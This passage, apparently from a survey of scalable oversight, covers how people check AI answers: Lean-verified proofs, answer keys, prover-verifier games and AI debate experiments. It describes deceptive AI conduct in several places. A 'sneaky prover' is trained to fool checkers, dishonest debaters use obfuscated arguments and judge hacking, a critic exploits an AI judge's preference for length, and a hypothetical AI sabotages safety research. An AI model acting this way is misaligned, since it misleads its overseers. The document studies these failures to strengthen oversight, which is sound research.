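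The mathematical physicist Peter Woit thinks the announcement was misleading. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), he points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. He says that OpenAI has proved only the weak kind. He disputes what the theorem amounts to, not whether Lean checked it properly. Jaffe co-wrote the official description, which is a reason to give the committee's reading some weight. Lean has removed the need to trust anyone about a million lines of reasoning, but two sets of experts still disagree about what the conclusion means, and a non-expert can't settle that by running the code again.

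A certificate also doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave an AI model a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, but the original expression is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors instead, and the code passed Lean's check. A user who saw only that it had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

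They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. At one point, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem. The paper may also be correct, but readers can't infer that from the certificate.

Experts are also needed to judge how much a result matters. A non-expert could take the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture as bad news for the simplex method, which businesses use to plan things like deliveries. The textbook version of the method moves from corner to corner along the edges of such a shape, but Huiberts says that real versions don't work like that, and that the smallest counterexample has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, a figure she got from an AI. Edward Witten, who wrote the Yang–Mills problem description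 with Jaffe, told Mint that OpenAI's proof was a very important milestone but unlikely to change how physicists work.

### Marking physics answers

Most of theoretical physics has no equivalent of Lean. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The best AI agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gave the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost under $3 each.

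To mark the answers, the researchers needed experts to solve the problems first. They also had to put the answers into a form that a computer could compare, because the same formula can be written in many ways. One problem was to calculate how quickly hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a solid. The researchers added values for quantities such as the particles' mass and speed, so that the answer became two numbers.

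When an agent and an expert independently arrive at the same hard-to-guess number, both are probably right. The answers weren't fully independent here, since some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their own problems. When the numbers differ, at least one is wrong, but a layperson can't tell which from the comparison alone. Several correct AI answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. A layperson who trusted the experts' answer key would have rejected those correct answers.

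### Training AI systems to be easier to check

If an answer is hard to check, its author might be able to rewrite it in a form that can be checked. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models to do this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school-level maths problems. They had found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to follow. So they trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions were correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted, and repeated this over several rounds.

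The verifier became harder to fool. The researchers also tested people with limited time to check each solution. As training went on, these people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the method also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. That is acceptable if users only ever see the helpful prover's solutions, but they would have to trust the developer to ensure this.

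In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask what a person would need in order to check an AI system's answer without trusting the system. In their procedure, the claim stays fixed while the person checks one detail after another. The person rejects the claim if a check fails and accepts it only after enough checks have passed. The person may also ask clarifying questions, but these don't count as evidence.

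The guarantee against false acceptance has two main conditions.

- Each check, if the person does it correctly, must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says.
- The person must have a known minimum chance of doing each check correctly, again whatever the AI says.

Suppose a check would expose a false claim with probability p, and a person does the check correctly with probability c. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − cp. The person multiplies the 1 − cp values for all the checks the claim has passed, and accepts the claim once the product is no higher than the risk she has chosen, such as 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that her chance of ever accepting a false claim is then no higher than that risk, even if the AI adapts its answers to her questions.

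A true claim can still fail a check if the person makes a mistake. The table assumes that each check has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, that the AI always responds adequately, and that the person accepts a 5% risk.

| Chance of doing each check correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 70% | 7 | 8% |

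These are minimums, because a botched check may still pass a true claim. But they show that someone who makes a mistake in one check in ten can be well protected against false claims and still reject many true ones.

The checks also have to be likely to expose errors. The paper's main example is an AI-written conference schedule, which the organiser checks by picking requirements at random, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. If the schedule breaks only one of 20 requirements, each check has a 5% chance of finding it. Even a perfect checker would need 59 random checks to get the risk of missing the error down to 5%, so it would be quicker to check all 20 requirements. Random checks save effort when a single error makes many of them fail. For example, Freivalds' test for the product of two large tables of numbers catches a wrong product at least half the time, even if only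 one entry is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested the procedure on people. In their simulations, one AI model questioned another. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models, but not for others. They also describe a 2020 experiment in which William Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Breaking an argument into smaller steps doesn't help much if people still can't tell which steps are wrong.

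For most everyday advice, nobody knows how likely a given question is to expose a mistake. The conference organiser can list every requirement before the AI answers, but a patient considering an operation has no such list, which is also why she couldn't spot what the one-sided leaflet left out.

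## Debate between AI systems in theory

The conference organiser who needed 59 random checks to find a broken requirement would need only one if a rival pointed it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system as the rival.

Debate between AI systems was proposed as a way to train them on tasks that people can't assess. People can train a system by demonstrating a task or, if they can't do it themselves, by rating the system's attempts. But some answers have flaws that a person would miss. A second system could point out a flaw, but the person might not be able to tell whether it was real. The first system would then need a chance to reply, the second a chance to answer the reply, and so on.

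The proposed solution is a game in which two copies of an AI system each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and a person then decides which copy gave more true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so the system should get better at winning over many games. After training, it can answer questions without a debate. People wouldn't have time to judge every game, so another model could learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the games.

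The debaters gain only by winning, like the competing advocates that economists have studied, but nobody assigns them a side and both can give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope that the best way to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. That hope depends on their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that only experiments can show where the claim holds.

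### From a holiday to a passport

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is impossible because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob says that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge started with a vague question about two very different places, but now only has to find out how long an expedited passport takes. If Bob is right and Alice has no further reply, Bob wins.

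The debaters never mention Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer. Alice should have used her strongest objection, so when the one about the passport fails, the judge can infer that her others would have failed too. She also can't start again by suggesting Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. A short exchange can therefore stand in for all the arguments the two could have made. But the inference depends on how good the debaters are. If Bali's hotels were all closed and Alice didn't know, the judge wouldn't find out.

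### What a weak judge could decide

Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all 100.

1. Alice has to say how many of the primes are in each half of the range. She says 15 up to 50, which is true, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many.
2. Bob points to the second half. Alice now has to divide her 11 primes between 51–75 and 76–100, and at least one of her new figures must be wrong.
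3. Bob points to a wrong figure each time. After seven halvings, Alice is making a false claim about a single number, such as that 99 is prime.
4. The judge tests 99, finds that it is 9 × 11, and declares Bob the winner.

If Alice had told the truth at the start, she could have kept telling it, and Bob would have had no error to point out. For numbers up to a trillion, the debate would need only 40 halvings.

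Irving and colleagues generalise this example. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to work out. If somebody supplies an answer, the judge can also settle questions like a sudoku, where the answer is quick to check. Allowing an opponent to reply can bring more questions within reach, and so can each further turn. If the number of turns can grow at a reasonable rate with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class that interactive proofs can also settle. The answer to a question q is yes if

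∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here the x's are the debaters' statements and H is the judge's quick check at the end. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge agrees with her.

Debate can be much simpler than an interactive proof. The judge can find out whether a position in Hex is winning by having the debaters play it out, since neither can beat a perfect opponent from a losing position.

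Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy because it assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computation, and that the judge never gets the final check wrong.

### Revealing a few pixels

They also tried a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to guess a digit from four or six randomly chosen bright pixels. Two AI debaters could see the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake any. The table shows how often the judge got the digit right.

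| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change digit | Debate, liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The paper's abstract compares the first and last columns, but the judge chose among ten digits in the first and between two in the last. The judge also chose among ten in the middle column, so its gains of 11.5 and 15 points over the first column are a fairer comparison. The increase from the middle column to the last shows how much it helps the judge when the liar must commit to one answer, even though the researchers let the liar use whichever wrong digit worked best.

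The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright.

The debaters' only advantage over the judge in this experiment was that they had seen the whole picture, from which anyone would recognise the digit. The researchers used this extra information as a substitute for better reasoning, because they had no systems that could reason better than people about most things. The result therefore provides little evidence about debates in which the debaters reason better than the judge.

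### Errors that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half of the range contains the lie. Barnes and Christiano's 2020 *Debate update* reports what happens when a debater in Bob's position doesn't know where the lie is. They had tested debates on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a trick that worked.

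Some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, Barnes and Christiano propose saving a copy of the system when it makes a statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued. Other debaters made claims that were all true but gave a false impression, as the conspiracy-promoting models did when they paltered. The new rules let the opponent dispute that the claims together support the answer.

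Researchers found no way to counter one debating trick, which they call the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know that the argument must contain an error, but neither knows where it is.

One example uses a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and neither debater can find them. In a slightly simplified version, Alice falsely claims that the number is prime and offers two statements as proof.

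- No number from 2 up to X divides it.
- No number from X up to its square root divides it.

If both were true, the number would be prime. Bob knows that at least one is false, but he can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. If there is only one factor in the whole range and he picks the wrong half, Alice's statement about that half is true and he loses. If he guesses right, she divides the half again and he has to guess again. For a number of 617 digits, he would need to guess right about 1,000 times in a row. Halving kept the prime-counting debate short, but here it makes Alice's lie very hard to expose.

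Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is known to be hard, so his failure to find one proves nothing. They were more worried that they could apparently construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied. They choose a sub-claim that supports the false answer and has about a 50% chance of being true, assume it is true, and repeat. After ten sub-claims, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 1,000, so the argument almost certainly contains a falsehood, but its author doesn't know which sub-claim is false.

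The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones may be long too, and a dishonest opponent can always say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 95% chance of finding no mistake, the same result as if the whole argument were sound.

Somebody who understood research methods could see the flaw in the study the mock jurors read about, and only had to get the jurors to understand it. But when an argument is obfuscated, the honest expert can't see the flaw either, so making the judge better at following explanations won't help.

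Barnes and Christiano conclude that the hope raised by the PSPACE theorem was too optimistic. If the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power. They add that experts are justified in being 90% confident of many things they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. For example, a doctor who has seen thousands of rashes may recognise one at a glance, but an argument in which her patient could check every step might be very long and quite unlike her own reasoning.

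### Arguments that survive a mistake

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed "doubly-efficient debate" in 2023. In its simplest form, Alice writes out the whole argument in steps the judge could check, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the method guarantees that an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation and that a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more.

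This works because the argument is short enough for Bob to check every step himself, so Alice can't hide an error from him. But requiring a short argument also limits the questions such a debate can settle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning may be short even when a version that people can judge is too long for the system to write out.

For longer arguments, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into sub-claims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice can then challenge an estimate, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If she has hidden an error so well that she can't find it herself, she won't know which estimate to challenge.

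The protocol works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in estimating the probability of each step don't change the conclusion. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be true isn't stable. If each step independently has a 99.99% chance of being true, the whole argument has a 90% chance of being sound, but if each has a 99.9% chance, it has only a 37% chance. No human judge could reliably tell those two probabilities apart. An honest debater whose correct argument is unstable therefore has to find a stable one, which may not exist.

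*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then either disputes one of them or shows that her conclusion depends too much on small errors, in which case she loses.

Suppose the judge would accept a claim in social science if most of the 99 published papers on it were correct and supported it. Alice says that 66 papers meet this standard. If fewer than half actually do, the true number is at most 49, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick from the 66 at random, without knowing which ones she is wrong about. Each pick has at least a 25% chance of being one of them, and eleven picks would include at least one more than 95% of the time.

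If Alice had said that only 50 of the 99 papers supported the claim, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Bob could object that her argument is too sensitive to error, and Alice would lose even if all 50 papers were sound. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on rough human judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. That seems right for a literature review. It would be a bad rule for mathematical proofs, which a single wrong step can invalidate, but software like Lean can check those.

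The new protocol also has a stronger guarantee, because each debater's best strategy on every question is to be honest, whatever the other does. In prover–estimator debate, honesty is the better strategy only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on how Alice cheats.

### How many human judgements does it take?

Even a sound protocol is useless if it takes too much human time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate a judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads which step Bob means, then checks its result against those inputs. For a calculation with m steps, each producing a single 0 or 1, the judge has to read about log₂(m) + 3 bits. That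 is 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion.

They prove that for every question in PSPACE, the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million bits long whose answer depends on every bit, the minimum is about 20. A hard question could need several times as many, which is still very few, although they say about 20 is enough however complex the question is. However, the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and therefore that Bob can always find the error.

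Exposing a lie takes many more human judgements if Bob has to search for it at random. In Li and colleagues' protocol, each disputed sub-claim may itself need breaking down, and Bob could miss the lie at any level. If he has a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false sub-claim at each of five levels, he will catch Alice in only about one debate in 1,024. The judge would need about 3,070 debates, each ending in one human judgement, to be 95% sure of exposing her. Checking everything would take far more judgements, about 9.5 billion if there were 99 sub-claims at each level.

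Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such arguments if it treats the person as a black box that answers questions. Doing so would require knowing something about how people reach their judgements.

### Judges with predictable weaknesses

All these protocols end with a person judging something simple, and the theorems assume that the person judges it correctly. Irving and colleagues already doubted that assumption in 2018. People tend to judge an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion, so a debater might win by telling them what they already believe. Irving and colleagues suggested that debate works if the judge's ability is above some threshold, but they didn't know whether people are above it.

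Random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with, since the judge can reconsider the question or several people can vote. Mistakes that people make consistently are more dangerous, because the debaters help to choose which question the judge finally answers. Suppose people are right about 99% of simple questions, and Alice can steer a debate towards any of 300 of them. If the questions people get wrong are spread randomly, there is a 95% chance that the 300 include at least one. Alice needs only one such question that suits her case, and training will reward her for finding it.

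Dishonest debaters could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, which is called judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata with showing how this could happen. Voudouris and his co-authors argue that what matters is how judges do on the questions a dishonest debater could steer them to, not how they do on average. AI judges have such weaknesses too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to win debates, and it learned to exploit the AI judge's preference for long answers until they limited its word count.

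Voudouris and his co-authors think a diverse jury might help. If each juror independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of 11 jurors will be right 92% of the time. But if a question fools 60% of people, a majority of 11 randomly chosen jurors will be right only 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. A larger jury is therefore more likely to be wrong on the questions that a dishonest debater would look for. Diversity helps only if different people fall for different tricks, so that fewer questions fool most of the jury.

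This may be hard to achieve with AI jurors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that juries made up of copies of one model made highly correlated errors, and that juries that mixed different models also did worse than independent jurors would have.

In 2025, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They imagine an AI system that does safety research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument that the system is safe consists of four claims.

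- Training has made the system good at the debate game.
- A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The system won't become much less honest while it is in use.
- The company can tolerate some mistakes.

The second claim depends on the judge, because a system could become very good at the game by learning to give false answers that people consistently reward. The first claim could fail because a system might avoid some strategies during training, so that training never rewards or punishes them. The fourth makes the others easier to defend, because a few wrong answers do little harm if training continues and can correct them. But it would not cover a system whose first serious mistake could be a disaster.

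The developer therefore has to assume something about how often people make systematic errors. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) treats human judges' answers as sometimes noisy and sometimes consistently wrong, and wants protocols that still work if the consistent errors affect at most a small share, ε, of questions. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could find out ε, since nobody knows the right answers to many of the questions people would have to judge. Researchers can measure people's errors on questions with known answers, but would then have to assume that people do about as well on the rest, even when a debater is looking for questions they get wrong.

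## Debate between AI systems with human judges

Since 2022, researchers have tested how well people judge debates, using questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges don't. Usually one debater argues for the right answer and another for a wrong one, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

The researchers also need something to compare the debate with. Some test how well judges do before the debate or without one. Others use consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

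### A story and a stopwatch

The first debate experiments used human debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had 14 experienced writers read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for one of two answers to each question about them. The writers had 500 characters for each argument and could add up to three short quotations from the story. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story before choosing an answer.

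Judges who saw only the story were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Judges who also saw the quotations were right 72% to 74% of the time. With the arguments added, they were right 68% to 72% of the time, so only the quotations helped. Every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1 percentage point more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones.

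The researchers used a time limit to create an information gap for these judges. Most people who read the whole story could answer the questions.

In the earlier study, the two sides had written separately, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in either argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Its 16 judges had up to five minutes for each decision. One question was about an alien spaceship that has trapped several people. The right answer was that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was that it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. The counter-argument to the wrong answer was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it included the ship's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

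On average, the second round didn't help judges either. Judges who read both rounds chose the right answer 72% of the time and the wrong one 21% of the time, and otherwise declined to answer. With only the story and the quotations, the figures were 75% and 18%. The small difference could be due to chance. When judges had a stronger reason to decline, they chose the wrong answer 13% or 14% of the time, with or without arguments.

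### Taking the story away

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let judges see only the parts of the story that debaters quoted. They recruited 19 people to debate and judge, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted quotations so the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Some judges read arguments by GPT-4 instead of people.

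| | Sessions | Judge was right |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% |

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer with no opponent deceived the judge 40% of the time. When people debated each other, the judge accepted the wrong answer 16% of the time. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because consultancy was added partway through and the participants changed over the months, but it was the first good evidence that having an opponent helps the judge.

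Judges also had to give probabilities. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so a judge who said "50%" and stopped at once would score −1. Judges of human debates did better than this on average, at −0.89, but judges of human consultancies did worse, at −1.24, even though they picked the right answer 74% of the time. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply, and a judge who gives the right answer a 1% chance loses 6.6 points.

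GPT-4 made no significant difference as a debater, mainly because it argued badly. It kept repeating quotations, and judges chose the correct answer more often when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). The later models that argued for conspiracy theories in experiments by Costello and colleagues were much more convincing, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

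AI debaters soon did better. Akbir Khan and colleagues used them in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), again with a text that the judge couldn't see. They held each debate twice, with the debaters swapping answers the second time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges in these debates were right up to 88% of the time.

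Khan and his co-authors also made their debaters more persuasive, and Carro and colleagues report that this made the judges more accurate. Accuracy could have fallen instead, because the debater with the wrong answer became more persuasive too. It rises only if persuasive skill helps the debater who is right more than the one who is wrong. Michael's results had hinted at the same pattern. Replacing GPT-4 with trained human debaters raised judges' accuracy in debates from 78% to 84%, but lowered it in consultancies from 80% to 74%.

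### What a quotation can settle

Skill may favour the truth in these experiments because the answer is written in the hidden text. In the question about the spaceship, a good debater on the right side will find the line about the masters, while even a skilled opponent can't quote a line about bounty hunters because there isn't one. The judge only has to read the quoted line, not reason better than before. A high score may therefore show only that debaters quote the hidden text and that people can understand what they are shown.

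This is what Milgrom and Roberts's argument about parties who can hide facts but not fake them would predict, even for a naive judge.

Judges did better with human debaters than with human consultants, even though the debaters revealed less of the story, on average 3.5% (less than a thousand characters) compared with 5.8%. The number of quotations therefore doesn't explain the results. The opposing debater helped by quoting what the other side had left out. Michael and colleagues reviewed the mistakes and found that in 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had overlooked evidence that would have helped. Better debaters should overlook less evidence, but judges would fail more often to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was better at lying.

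Michael's team acknowledges that it tested only a limited kind of gap, in which the debaters had a text and the judge didn't. It is unclear how much of the benefit would remain if the debaters had nothing to quote.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Hardly any of the judges in Michael's experiment had a view about the stories beforehand, but judges would often have one on medicine or politics. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones to assess factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds that a claim was true or false, citing scientific sources the researchers had supplied. Judges could question the GPT-4o copies.

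| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The results for consultancy also show how readily people believe a single AI adviser. Judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, a discrimination of 21 percentage points. When judges had started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they gave it up about half the time. Mainstream judges gave it up 60% of the time and sceptics 39%, but this difference is uncertain because it wasn't significant in a statistical model that allowed for each person judging several claims. People who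 trust science may also trust an adviser who cites scientific papers, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies. Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). A judge who always claimed to be 50% sure would have scored 0.25, which is slightly worse than the debate score and much better than the consultancy score.

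These debaters had read sources that the judges hadn't, so there was an information gap. There was probably some ability gap too, since a layperson may not know how much a laboratory study of masks shows about wearing one on a bus. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two gaps. The 7-point gain is real progress on claims people had already heard a lot about, but three verdicts in ten were still wrong.

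### From 41% to 58%

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published the largest set of human experiments so far, with 507 participants. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and mirror molecules. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no hidden text, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged one debate or consultancy and answered the question before and after it.

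One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. The debater defending the true statement mentioned Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. The other insisted that no aircraft could reliably fly passengers at supersonic speed, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had seen Concorde could reject that, but other judges had only the AIs' conflicting claims to go on.

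| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The rise of 16 points is statistically significant, but 57.6% is close to the 50% that guessing would give. With 92 judges, the confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so the final figure could be above 50% by chance. The 9-point difference between the final figures for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

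The stronger evidence is which judges changed their minds. If the debate had only made judges guess again, those who were right would have switched about as often as those who were wrong, as happened after a consultancy. After a debate, 35% of the judges who had been wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who had been right. So these debates moved judges towards the truth, though most of those who were wrong at first didn't change their minds.

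The starting figure of 41.3% depends on how the researchers designed the experiment. They wrote false statements to seem plausible. They also asked participants a more general question first, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and kept roughly equal numbers who got it right and wrong by randomly removing people from the larger group. Accuracy on the specific question rose from 62% to 70% among participants who had answered the general question correctly, and from 20% to 44% among the rest.

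If 80% of the judges had started with the right general belief and each group had behaved as it did, accuracy would have risen from 53% to 65%. If only 20% had, it would have risen from 28% to just under 50%. The same debates would have produced a gain of 12 points in the first case and 21 in the second. A large gain can therefore mean that the judges started out badly misinformed, so gains are hard to compare across experiments.

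The answer key is another weak point. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources, but no outside experts checked them. For example, they counted as true the general statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether it has depends on what counts as an organ.

Another 89 people watched a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that the benefit of the debate carried over to the new question, but this result was not significantly better than guessing.

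### Voting and talking it over

Judges who are each right 58% of the time might be more useful in groups. Carro and colleagues put judges who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges' votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

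The highest accuracy in the human experiments, 65.3%, comes from reanalysing judgements that people had made alone. It exceeds the result of ordinary voting by only two correct groups out of 72. In the three experiments that supplied these groups, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after the debate. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three should be right about 63% of the time, which is what the researchers found. More judges might therefore raise accuracy further, as long as a question doesn't mislead most of them in the same way.

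Judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. In a pooled sample of judges who had seen a debate, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the sample.

Discussion didn't improve accuracy in other groups, where two to four people talked about the debate online for 3 to 10 minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, and became more confident. With the Linda puzzle, the person who had the answer could show the others why it was right, but nobody in these groups could show the others that the United States had banned supersonic flights.

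### AI judges in the same experiments

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges, which mostly began with far better answers than people. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 93% to 96% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, but both changes could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%, so the debates led it to abandon correct answers.

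The researchers think that most of these models already knew the facts from their training, so the debate could add little. They therefore also instructed models to start from a mistaken general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 4% to 20%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%. These results are hard to interpret, since a model may keep defending a mistaken belief because its instructions told it to hold one.

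AI judges generally weren't more accurate in groups. Groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 49% of the time after the debate, and 44% after they had to reach a consensus. Groups of seven were no more accurate than groups of three. Groups of seven drawn from several models did improve through discussion, from 58% to 64%. But these judges also had different invented backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

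Rahman and colleagues had more success with invented backgrounds, giving copies of GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. After a debate, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judges' backgrounds, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a background and 70.1% for people. But the backgrounds didn't make the model judge more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with them on 66% of debates with a background and 68% without. Two judges who were right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would agree on about 61% of debates.

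### If the AI is usually right

Researchers have consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time to imitate a worst case, in which an AI system has learned in training to defend whatever answer it gives. But the AI systems people consult are often right far more than half the time, and when they are, a mediocre judge can do harm by overruling them.

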